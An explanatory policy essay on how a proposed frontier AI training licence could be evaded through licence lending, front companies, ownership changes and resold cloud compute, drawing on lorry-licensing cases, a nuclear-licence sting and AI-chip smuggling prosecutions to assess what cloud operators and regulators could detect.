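# Keeping a frontier AI licence with its real holder: licence lending, front companies and resold compute

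## What a frontier training licence would be and who would check it

A frontier training licence would be a public authority's permission for a named developer to train an AI model using more than a set amount of computation. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Many developers rent those chips from a cloud company, which is therefore well placed to check the licence, and researchers who have worked on the question mostly give the cloud company that role.

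No international frontier training licence is in force as of early December 2026. If one came into force, its weak point would be that anyone with the login could use the machines, not only the company named on the licence.

In a hypothetical case of licence lending, Alder AI holds a licence for one training run of up to 5×10^26 FLOP (a unit of computation, explained below). Birch Labs has no licence, and Cedar Cloud operates the data centre. Alder books Cedar's machines, shows its licence, which is accurate in every detail, and then lets Birch's engineers train Birch's model on the machines.

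Alder is the *holder*, the legal entity to which the authority issued the licence. Cedar is the *operator*, the cloud or data-centre company that checks the licence and supplies the computing capacity. Birch is the *real user*, the party that directs the training, pays for it or receives the trained model, whatever name is on the licence. The *presenter* is whoever shows the licence to Cedar to get capacity. This might be Alder, a subsidiary, a broker, or a Birch employee using Alder's account. If Alder knows that Birch is using its licence, this is *licence lending*.

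### How much training a licence would permit

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic on a computer, typically the addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure a total amount of work. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measure how fast a chip or a whole cluster of chips can do that work. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommend setting legal thresholds by the total, because operators already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into FLOP:

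*total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of use*

The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimate that a run of that size needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of the time, for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. The estimate is rough. If an H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, those inputs give 1.6×10^26 operations, so about 38,000 chips would reach the threshold. On the same assumptions, Alder's licence would cover roughly 190,000 H100s for 90 days, or a smaller number of newer chips. Cedar would be unlikely to miss a run of that size, but it might well fail to notice whose run it was.

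The count is also inexact, because developers experiment before and during a big run. Egan and Heim estimate that a project uses two to four times as much computation in total as the training itself. Alder could therefore honestly rent 1×10^27 to 2×10^27 FLOP of capacity to complete its one licensed run. A run for Birch could fit within Alder's ordinary margin without making the bill look odd, though this is an inference, since nobody has operated such a licence.

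### The proposals, and what governments have done

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most sweeping scheme, a worldwide regime with the power to stop frontier training altogether by blocking training runs above a threshold. One author belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. The regime, modelled on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, would combine licensing with chip export controls, production quotas, a global registry of chips and identity checks on buyers of computing capacity. A fixed FLOP threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms produce the same capability from less computation, so the paper suggests that an expert panel revise it regularly with the help of capability tests. The paper does not claim that the political will for any of this exists.

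In the United States, the closest thing to a training licence is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Accounts differ on what would follow the pause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes credentials that a laboratory would need to work on advanced AI at all, in return for giving the new Department of Artificial Intelligence complete access to its infrastructure. The difference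 matters to a data-centre operator such as Cedar, which would have no approval to inspect when training starts if approval were required only before deployment. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November elections.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies rather than individual training runs. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes her framework, which is not yet a bill, as modelled on the oversight of national banks. Congress would charter AI companies worth $1 billion or more, a new federal authority would charter smaller ones, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. No company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Jayapal's stated reason for this rule is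 competition, but it would also help with licence checking, because the infrastructure operator could never be the same company as the developer.

Other American drafts would apply later, to finished models. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938 (copy on congress.wiki), would forbid deployment of an advanced system unless its developer complies with a federal evaluation programme, and would impose fines of at least $1 million a day. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft that is narrower still. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, a federal judge could suspend a model under this draft at the Commerce Department's request, but only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

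News from the last weeks of 2026 suggests that governments are still deciding what to regulate. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was preparing to warn Parliament of "huge risks" from frontier models, and that he wants to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to discuss AI. Earlier that month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed controls on training, and a power to stop, among the gaps in British law. Australia announced mandatory protections and a regulator for frontier AI companies on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation or thresholds, and the duties it lists (security controls, independent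 evaluation, incident reports) do not include a licence to train. In the United States, Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what shape AI legislation will take.

The usual objection to licensing is that it is expensive and protects the leading companies. Large firms have compliance departments and may end up helping to write the rules. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the draft's author is a company the law would regulate. Banking, the source of much of the thinking about customer checks, suggests the cost could be high. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

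Supporters of licensing answer concerns about competition by proposing a high threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. That threshold would then have covered only a handful of models. Heim and colleagues expect their measures to have a limited effect on competition because they apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

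This answer seems right about cost, since anyone with that budget can afford the paperwork, but it is weaker on whether licensing protects incumbents. The few companies above the threshold include challengers trying to catch up, and they would be hurt most by an authority that is slow or grants few licences. Training runs also keep growing, so a threshold that covers a handful of developers one year will cover more later. The harder a licence is to get, the more an unlicensed company will pay to borrow one.

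### Why the check falls to the operator

Export licences for chips are still the nearest working system to a training licence. When Egan and Heim wrote, the United States restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China but not the rental of the same chips over the internet. They argued that rental is in one respect easier to control. An operator can cut off a rented chip at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported one. The operator also already knows how many hours each customer has used. There are also far fewer operators with enough chips for frontier training than there are banks.

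Their proposal was a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a supplier establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The government would set a threshold in total FLOP. Operators would track each customer's accumulating chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. They would have to finish the check before the customer crossed the threshold or else end its access. The operator would compare the customer's proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, board and ultimate owners with government registries. It would also ask what the computation was for and, "where relevant", who was subleasing it. After that it would watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, keep records, and report customers who matched a government list of high-risk features.

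Egan and Heim expected evasion and drew their examples from finance. Bank customers had split deposits to stay under a $10,000 reporting limit, and a developer might split a training run across accounts or operators in the same way. They proposed that operators share information to counter this, though American antitrust law might hinder such sharing. They also expected shell companies, which are registered companies with no real business, staff or assets. To counter these, they hoped for new ownership-disclosure rules and for government spot checks, which seemed practical because there were so few customers to check.

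Neither remedy does much about Alder. Alder is a real company with real staff and known owners, and it has not split anything. It would pass a KYC check because the check establishes who the customer is, and the customer is Alder. Only the question about subleasing partly addresses the problem, and Cedar would be relying on Alder for the answer.

Heim and colleagues widened the operator's job the following year. They say operators can secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers say about themselves and their workloads, and enforce rules by withholding capacity. Their examples of enforcement include refusing a large training run until the developer proves that it has the necessary approvals, which amounts to checking a licence. They apply the same duties to technology companies that train in their own data centres, so that a developer cannot avoid the checks by calling its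 use internal, although such a company would be checking itself.

They also used published privacy policies and interviews with large and small providers to examine what operators already know. Operators hold names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses customers log in from, much of which customers can fake. They also keep billing records of which chips a customer used and for how long, which are very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. Operators collect data on power consumption and network traffic within the cluster, which a customer could disguise with some loss of performance. They normally cannot see the customer's code or data, by design.

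Cedar's records are poorly suited to the Alder case. Its most reliable records show how much computation a customer used, while its records of who used it are the easiest to falsify. Cedar also cannot see the customer's code and training data, which might settle the question. Better workload monitoring would be of limited help, because even a perfect classifier would establish only that somebody was training a large model, not who it was. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but they warn that this may not carry over to commercial data centres.

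Some of this programme briefly became American policy. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require operators to report foreign customers who train frontier models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule under which operators and their foreign resellers would verify the identities and owners of foreign customers. Domestic developers were to report their own runs, and no operator would confirm those reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes his own order of June 2026 as setting up a voluntary process through which developers share models with the government before release. That process does not include a licence that an operator could check.

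### What Cedar would have to find out

Suppose the licence exists and someone presents it at Cedar. Cedar has to check that it is authentic, meaning that the authority issued it and nobody has altered it. A digital signature or a query to the authority's register would do that. Cedar also has to check that the licence is still valid. It may have expired, the authority may have suspended it, or, because Alder's licence covers a single run, Alder may already have used it at another data centre. Checking this requires a register that the authority keeps current and every operator consults. Building one would take effort but is a familiar kind of task.

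Then Cedar has to establish whether the training is for Alder. The register cannot settle this, because the authority knew only whom it was licensing on the day of issue. The lending happens afterwards, and Cedar is a party to almost none of the arrangements involved: a contract or payment between Alder and Birch, who holds the account passwords, and where the finished model goes.

Any one of these facts would also prove little if Cedar came across it. Licensed developers hire outside engineers, sign contracts through subsidiaries, take money from investors who expect early access, and train models for paying customers. Alder could do all of these things in a training run that was entirely its own.

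## How a valid licence comes to serve someone else

Birch could take Alder's place at most of the steps between the authority's decision to license Alder and a finished model. The authority issues the licence to Alder, a company with a name and a registration number. Somebody opens an account at Cedar in Alder's name, and somebody pays the bills. Cedar assigns a cluster of chips to the account, and somebody starts the training job on it. The job produces a file of *weights*, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of that file has the model.

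In a full loan, Birch pays for the job, runs it and receives the model. Cedar can match the name on the licence to the name on the account, but its records are less useful for detecting these later steps. Birch may send Alder the money first, so that the payment comes from Alder's bank. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require providers to log access to large-scale computing against a verified identity. That would help if Birch's engineers had their own logins, but if they borrow Alder's, the log will show Alder. The weights can also go to Birch after the job ends, when Cedar has nothing left to monitor.

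### Six routes from Alder's licence to Birch's model

The claims about Alder below are inferences, but regulators of lorries, radioactive materials and AI chips have had to deal with most of the same arrangements.

The simplest way is for the holder to lend the licence willingly. *The consequences of licence lending* (2016), a notice from the enforcement agency DVSA, says that the traffic commissioners who license British lorry and bus companies regularly encounter this. Licensed companies display a disc on each vehicle. In a case described in the Institute of Transport Administration's *Licence lending spells end of vehicle operations for two businesses* (2019), a licence holder rented one of its discs to an unlicensed firm for a daily fee. The borrower also gave the holder money to meet the requirement that operators have enough funds. DVSA found out when it came across the vehicle and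 saw that the disc did not name the business running it. Both firms were convicted, and the lender lost its licence.

If Alder lends its licence to Birch in this way, the licence, account and invoices are all genuine, but the claim that the training is Alder's own is false. Alder would pass even a KYC check as broad as the one in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which covers a customer's owners, key personnel and stated purpose. A check on whether Alder could afford the run would also fail, because Birch could supply the money, as the lorry borrower did. Somebody would have to examine the run itself to find out who was logged in, who was giving instructions and where the weights were going. This is harder than stopping a lorry, because the people running a training job may be in another country.

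Use by an affiliate can look almost identical and be innocent. Suppose the engineers work for Alder Research, a sister company with the same owner and office. The only false statement may be a company name on a form. British guidance for vehicle operators is strict about this. The Senior Traffic Commissioner's *Statutory document 5* explains that the legal entity operating the vehicles must hold the licence, and that a new company number means a new licence. It also describes an exception under which a parent company's goods licence can cover a subsidiary if both have a real establishment in Great Britain.

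Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that under American chip controls, the duty to get an export licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on where it operates. Exporters must therefore trace a customer's ultimate owners. An ownership check of this kind would approve Alder Research because it has the same owner as Alder, but a comparison of company numbers would reject it. Which result is correct depends on how the licensing law defines a related company.

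In the front-company version, Birch sets up Alder solely to apply for the licence, much as evaders of chip export controls have set up companies to buy hardware. The authority issues a genuine licence on the basis of a false application. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, has shown how little a front company can need to get a licence. In 2007 its undercover agents posed as West Virginia businessmen and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to buy radioactive material. PBS News Hour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007) reports that they got it with a post-office box, a phone number and a fax machine.

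The Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting* quotes an NRC commissioner as saying afterwards, "We've fixed the problem." The NRC would now visit applicants or, in some cases, have their officials come to its offices. GAO later tried again with another fake company. It applied three times and succeeded once, with one of the 37 states that issue such licences themselves, according to White (2016) on the NRC's blog. Three applications are too few to show how much the visits helped, but a fake company could still get a real licence. Forged and stolen licences are easier to deal with. A query to the authority's register would expose a forgery, like the one GAO used in a later test to buy radioactive material through shell companies, and the holder of a stolen licence has good reason to report the theft.

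Cedar could repeat some of the authority's work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers compare a customer's declared business and intended use with registry filings, annual reports and financial statements, but acknowledges that shell companies can get round this. A company formed last month with no accounts ought to fail such a check, but one that Birch set up three years ago and gave a modest real business would probably pass. Heim and colleagues suggest using banks' most intensive checks, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer's owners.

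A licence obtained honestly can come to serve someone else if its holder is later sold. For example, Alder applies honestly and gets its licence, and then Birch buys Alder. Holders of standard British lorry licences must report a change of name, legal form or address within 28 days, according to the Senior Traffic Commissioner, but a buyer can acquire the shares without changing any of these. The register would still show that Alder holds a valid licence, and the ownership check in Cedar's files would date from the day Alder opened its account. Only a new ownership check before the run would reveal the buyer.

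The United States has recently dealt with a related problem in chip exports. In November 2026, its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule on foreign data centres that supply computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed places. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such companies after it has received the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this holds even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original deal. A training licence could similarly set conditions that apply throughout the training run.

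Resale puts a customer between Alder and the real user. Alder rents more capacity than it needs and sells the surplus to a broker, who sells it to Birch. Alder has misled Cedar if it claimed the capacity was for its own use. If Alder declared the resale, the false statement may be the broker's, and Alder may never have heard of Birch. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers this by including "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a restricted company. American chip sellers must also obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers when capacity exceeds the equivalent of about 758 H100s (National Law Review, 2026). Alder's licensed run would need about 190,000, so a resale large enough for frontier training would be far above that threshold.

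Training under contract is the hardest arrangement to tell from honest work. Birch hires Alder to build a model to Birch's specification. Alder's engineers run the job under Alder's logins, and Birch receives the weights. An inspector who checked only who operated the cluster would find nothing wrong. British tribunals have faced a similar question about drivers. In the Senior Traffic Commissioner's summary of one ruling, on bus licensing, the deciding question is who the driver works for. Under another ruling, the licence holder is expected to have transparent paperwork on how it runs the business, engages drivers and allocates money. In Alder's case, an inspector would similarly examine the contract, the payments and the delivery of the weights, and apply whatever test of control the law adopts.

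Applied to Alder's licence, the routes compare as follows.

| Route | What is genuine | What is false | Who knows | What it passes | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing loan | Licence, account, invoices | That the training is Alder's own | Alder and Birch | Register query; KYC on Alder | Inspecting the run: logins, instructions, destination of weights |
| Affiliate use (can be lawful) | Licence, group ownership records | That the company training is the company licensed | The group, which may see nothing wrong | Register query; ownership check | Comparing company numbers with the employer of the people running the job |
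| Front company | Licence, incorporation papers | That Alder applied on its own behalf | Birch and whoever runs Alder | Register query; KYC based on documents | Visiting the applicant and tracing its owners and money before issue |
| Sale after issue (lawful if the authority approves) | Licence, original application | That Alder's owners are still those the authority assessed | Buyer, seller and Alder's managers | Register query; KYC from when the account opened | A new ownership check just before training |
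| Resale (can be lawful) | Licence, rental and resale contracts | That Alder will use the capacity, or what the customer told Alder | Alder knows of the resale but perhaps not of Birch | Register query; KYC on Alder | KYC on Alder's customers and on theirs |
| Contract training (can be lawful) | Licence, account, staff, logins | That the model is for Alder | Alder and Birch | Register query; KYC; a check of who is logged in | The contract, the payments and the delivery of weights |

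### Deceived and colluding holders

Cedar's options depend heavily on whether Alder is a victim or a participant. Alder could be a victim if a broker lied to it, a sister company used its account without asking, or an employee sold access on the side. Suppose Cedar then tells Alder's head office that someone has presented Alder's licence for 100,000 chips starting on Monday. Alder will object, because someone else is about to use up its licence and leave it to answer for the result. Better passwords, cryptographic keys and alerts all help here, because Alder wants them to work.

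If Birch is paying Alder, Alder will reply to the same message by confirming the booking. It will also hand over its keys, approve each login and tell Birch's engineers what to say if anyone calls. Checking that Alder consents can't stop a loan, because Alder has consented. Cedar would need evidence from other sources, such as bank records, former employees or an inspection of the run, or else the authority would have to make lending too risky to be worth the fee. A front company is at least as uncooperative, and after a sale the people who answer Cedar's messages work for the new owner.

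The lorry case fits this pattern. The lender kept taking its daily fee until DVSA checked the vehicle, and it ended the agreement and returned the money only after that check. Published cases are the ones that regulators discovered, so we can't infer from them how many loans go unnoticed.

Some holders know that someone else is using their licence but don't realise this is illegal. DVSA distinguishes them from companies that knowingly break the law. The lorry lender claimed to have made enquiries and to have believed the arrangement was lawful, although the discs have "not transferrable" printed on the back. Clearer rules might be enough for a holder who makes this mistake honestly. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has lawyers, so ignorance would be a poor excuse for lending its licence outright. Ignorance is more believable when a corporate group has moved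 a project from one subsidiary to another.

A company can also be both deceived and colluding, because if Alder's cluster manager lets Birch in for a bribe, the directors may know nothing. The Senior Traffic Commissioner explains that, under British law, a company is guilty of letting someone use its goods licence with intent to deceive only if a director, or someone with general direction of the company, knew. This protects companies from liability for rogue staff, but it also gives directors a reason not to ask. Cedar should therefore send its alerts to someone other than the person who runs the account.

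The American chip rule is tougher on people who avoid finding out. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The National Law Review reports that if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the chip seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. A similar presumption for training licences would make it dangerous for Alder's directors not to check a broker's customers. It would also put pressure on honest holders whose clients have good reasons for confidentiality.

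### When use by someone else should be allowed

A ban on anyone but the holder using a licence would be easy to write, but it would also stop honest developers from working through subsidiaries, training models for clients or reselling spare capacity. Existing regimes leave room for such arrangements. One example is the British exception for subsidiaries. Another is the BIS rule, which provides for case-by-case review of licence applications from data centres that would serve restricted companies. The rule also adds a licence requirement for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies with an American ultimate parent as long as the required reports are filed.

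Such uses are acceptable because the authority knows about the real user and has had a chance to object. A loan or a front company depends on hiding the real user from the authority. One of the cases DVSA describes suggests that telling the authority matters, even if Birch is a competent developer that might have qualified by itself. A lorry company let an unlicensed firm run a fuel tanker on its licence, although the company's director had no experience or knowledge of transporting dangerous goods. The regulator had assessed the lorry company, not the firm carrying the fuel. An authority that had examined Alder's safety procedures would know equally little about Birch's.

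Permitting some uses gives a dishonest holder better cover, because Alder could call its loan to Birch a training contract. The rules would therefore have to make Alder name every affiliate, customer or client involved before training starts, and report any change of ownership before the new owner uses the licence. Alder could still lie, but somebody there would have to sign a specific false statement, which should be easier to prosecute than a failure to mention Birch.

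## Front companies in the evasion of AI-chip export controls

A front company deals openly with suppliers or officials to hide whom it acts for. American prosecutors say smugglers have used such companies to buy AI chips. The US Commerce Department has required a licence for sending the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Until November 2026, it let companies send the same chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. A buyer in China therefore needed somebody else to place the order and a believable customer in a country where no licence was required.

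American prosecutions show how front companies are used to evade export controls on AI chips. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) concerns Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that allegedly bought chips for China and never took part in a property deal. The department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes ALX Solutions, a small exporter in El Monte, California. Operation Gatekeeper, the subject of the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, led to guilty pleas from a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu.

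The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of Super Micro, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to pose as the buyer.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

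| Case | Period | Hardware | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | September 2023 to November 2025 | 400 A100 chips exported; agents stopped 50 H200 chips and ten supercomputers containing H100s | $3.89 million wired from China | Four people charged in November 2025; still allegations |
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | At least 21 shipments to Singapore and Malaysia | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged in August 2025; outcome unclear |
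| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 to May 2025 | More than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips, including attempted exports | Chips worth at least $160 million; more than $50 million wired from China | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; charges against two other men announced that December |
| Super Micro servers | 2024 to 2025 | Servers containing restricted Nvidia chips | $2.5 billion in purchases, of which at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks | Broker pleaded guilty in autumn 2026; co-founder denies the charges; Taiwan manager at large |

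The Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Some reports give $2.5 billion as the value of the hardware that went to China, but in the department's summary that is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought.

The broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, admitted four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not settle the case against the other two. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, is due in court in May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), and Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

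*Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national in June to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips. This may be the ALX case, but the public summary names neither the defendant nor a company.

### From incorporation to payment

A front company can be very small. ALX's founders set it up shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences, and PC Gamer's *Alleged 3-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions of dollars’* describes it as a three-person firm. The US attorney in the Hao Global case told reporters that the company had "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*).

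Other companies in these cases were more substantial, and screening only for empty companies would miss them. Benlin Yuan, one of the two men charged alongside Hsu's case, ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. The Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case became one of the manufacturer's biggest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in one quarter, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*.

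A front company needs to explain why it wants chips. Resale is a convenient explanation because a reseller can order large quantities without owning a data centre. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that Hsu claimed to be reselling to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand, while companies in China were sending him leads.

Janford's cover story was much weaker. The company had a false office address, and in May one of its owners tried to rename it "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to Axelbank, in *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. The US attorney said he couldn't see why a Tampa estate agency would be sending AI chips to Malaysia. Janford got the chips anyway, because a poor cover story is enough if the seller is in on the scheme. One supplier was an Alabama electronics company whose owner is among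 the accused. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, puts Janford's payments to him at $2 million.

Fortune (2025) reports that the Janford defendants allegedly looked for buyers in China before placing orders through Janford and a second American company.

A careful supplier asks who will use the chips and where before selling them, so a front company has to lie in its answers. In the Super Micro case, the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared records showing that the Southeast Asian company would use the servers itself. In Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors say that straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else, claimed that some of the chips were for American customers. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so a buyer who makes this claim avoids the question of destination.

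Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises sellers to identify the end user even when the buyer is American, and to consider asking for a signed end-use certificate. Cloud companies would need the same advice, because the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made them verify their foreign customers, but Hao Global, a Texas company with an American owner, would have looked domestic.

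A front company can deceive a seller more easily with help from the seller's own staff. Liaw and the Taiwan manager, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, allegedly told the Southeast Asian company to place orders with the manufacturer they both worked for. The false paperwork was then mainly meant to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, which had to approve the sales.

ALX then allegedly sent its chips to freight forwarders (companies that arrange transport for other people's cargo) in Singapore and Malaysia. Super Micro's servers often went from the United States to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer in Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China.

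Relabelling hides what the goods are from customs officers and anyone else who handles them. According to the complaint against Fanyue Gong, the other man charged in connection with Hsu's case, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. The shipping papers listed the chips as generic computer parts. Dennis reports that Hsu's shipments were described as "adapter modules" and "computer servers".

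Finally, the front company has to be paid without revealing that the money comes from China. ALX seems to have made little effort to hide this. It received no payments from the companies to which it was supposedly exporting, but many from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Hsu took payment through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to CyberScoop, but investigators still traced more than $50 million to China.

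In a newer case, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges in October against the owner of Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the company allegedly declared customers in Malaysia and Singapore, and that two Malaysian shipment companies paid it more than $176 million in 2024. A bank comparing the payments with the declared destinations would have found them consistent, though it might have wondered why shipment companies were paying for AI servers.

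### What exposed them

Prosecutors publish the evidence they plan to use, which may not be what first raised suspicion. For example, investigators often look at bank records because they already have a suspect. The cases are therefore a better guide to the traces that front companies leave than to which checks catch the most of them.

In the ALX case, the main evidence came from payments. Investigators compared export records, business records and company websites, and found that the companies receiving the goods were not the ones paying for them. They then searched the office and seized two phones, which allegedly held messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

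The Earthmade evidence also depends on comparing records. One purchase order to an American manufacturer covered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, one of the conspirators emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The order and the packing list would have looked ordinary to a supplier, which had no reason to see the email.

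Physical inspection mattered more in Operation Gatekeeper. In February 2025, investigators in Atlanta seized circuit boards for AI chips, shipped with misleading paperwork. At a New Jersey warehouse, an undercover agent watched workers put SANDKYAN labels on Nvidia products. One worker told investigators that Gong gave instructions in an encrypted group chat and that the workers got cash. A front that handles thousands of chips needs workers, any of whom could become a witness. Prosecutors also allege that after authorities detained some equipment, Yuan directed discussions about a story that would get it released.

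The Janford announcement leaves out what first drew attention to the company. Law enforcement stopped the last two of Janford's four alleged exports, so investigators had presumably identified the company by then. The first two, which included all 400 A100s, had already gone through.

The Super Micro case is the most useful one for designing inspections, because the alleged front company prepared for two. As the Southeast Asian company's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance team held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). By the time of an audit in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly gone to China and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, and that one auditor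 was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

Some of the dummies were used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. The day before, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded this. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

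The auditors in August counted objects and found the expected number. Switching on a random sample would probably have exposed the replicas, since they did not work. Checking the serial numbers would not have been enough, because the stickers could be moved. The general problem is that the front knew what the inspectors would look at and had time to prepare it.

Suppliers sometimes stop a front company before any chips ship. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to buy chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one defendant, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023. He signed a certification that the servers were not for China and later transferred a deposit of more than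 $20 million. The sale still fell through when a further review could not verify the end user.

These are all cases that somebody noticed, and undetected fronts may have been better run. A property company buying AI chips is conspicuous, and so is an exporter whose customers never pay it. A front with a real computing business, local bank accounts and no relabelling crew would leave far fewer traces.

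The published sums also don't show how much smuggling there is. Dennis counts roughly $974 million across four cases, but this total combines the value of servers in some cases with wire transfers in another. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, considers chip smuggling widespread, according to CyberScoop.

### Sophgo and the 2025 rule for foundries

A restricted company can also use an intermediary before the chips are made. Most chip designers send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. The largest is TSMC, in Taiwan. If TSMC is not allowed to make AI chips for a restricted company, another designer might order them on that company's behalf.

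Press reports in late 2024 described a suspected case. The research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under American export restrictions, and found a chip made by TSMC. The chip reportedly matched one that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, and the reports did not establish how the chip got into Huawei's processor.

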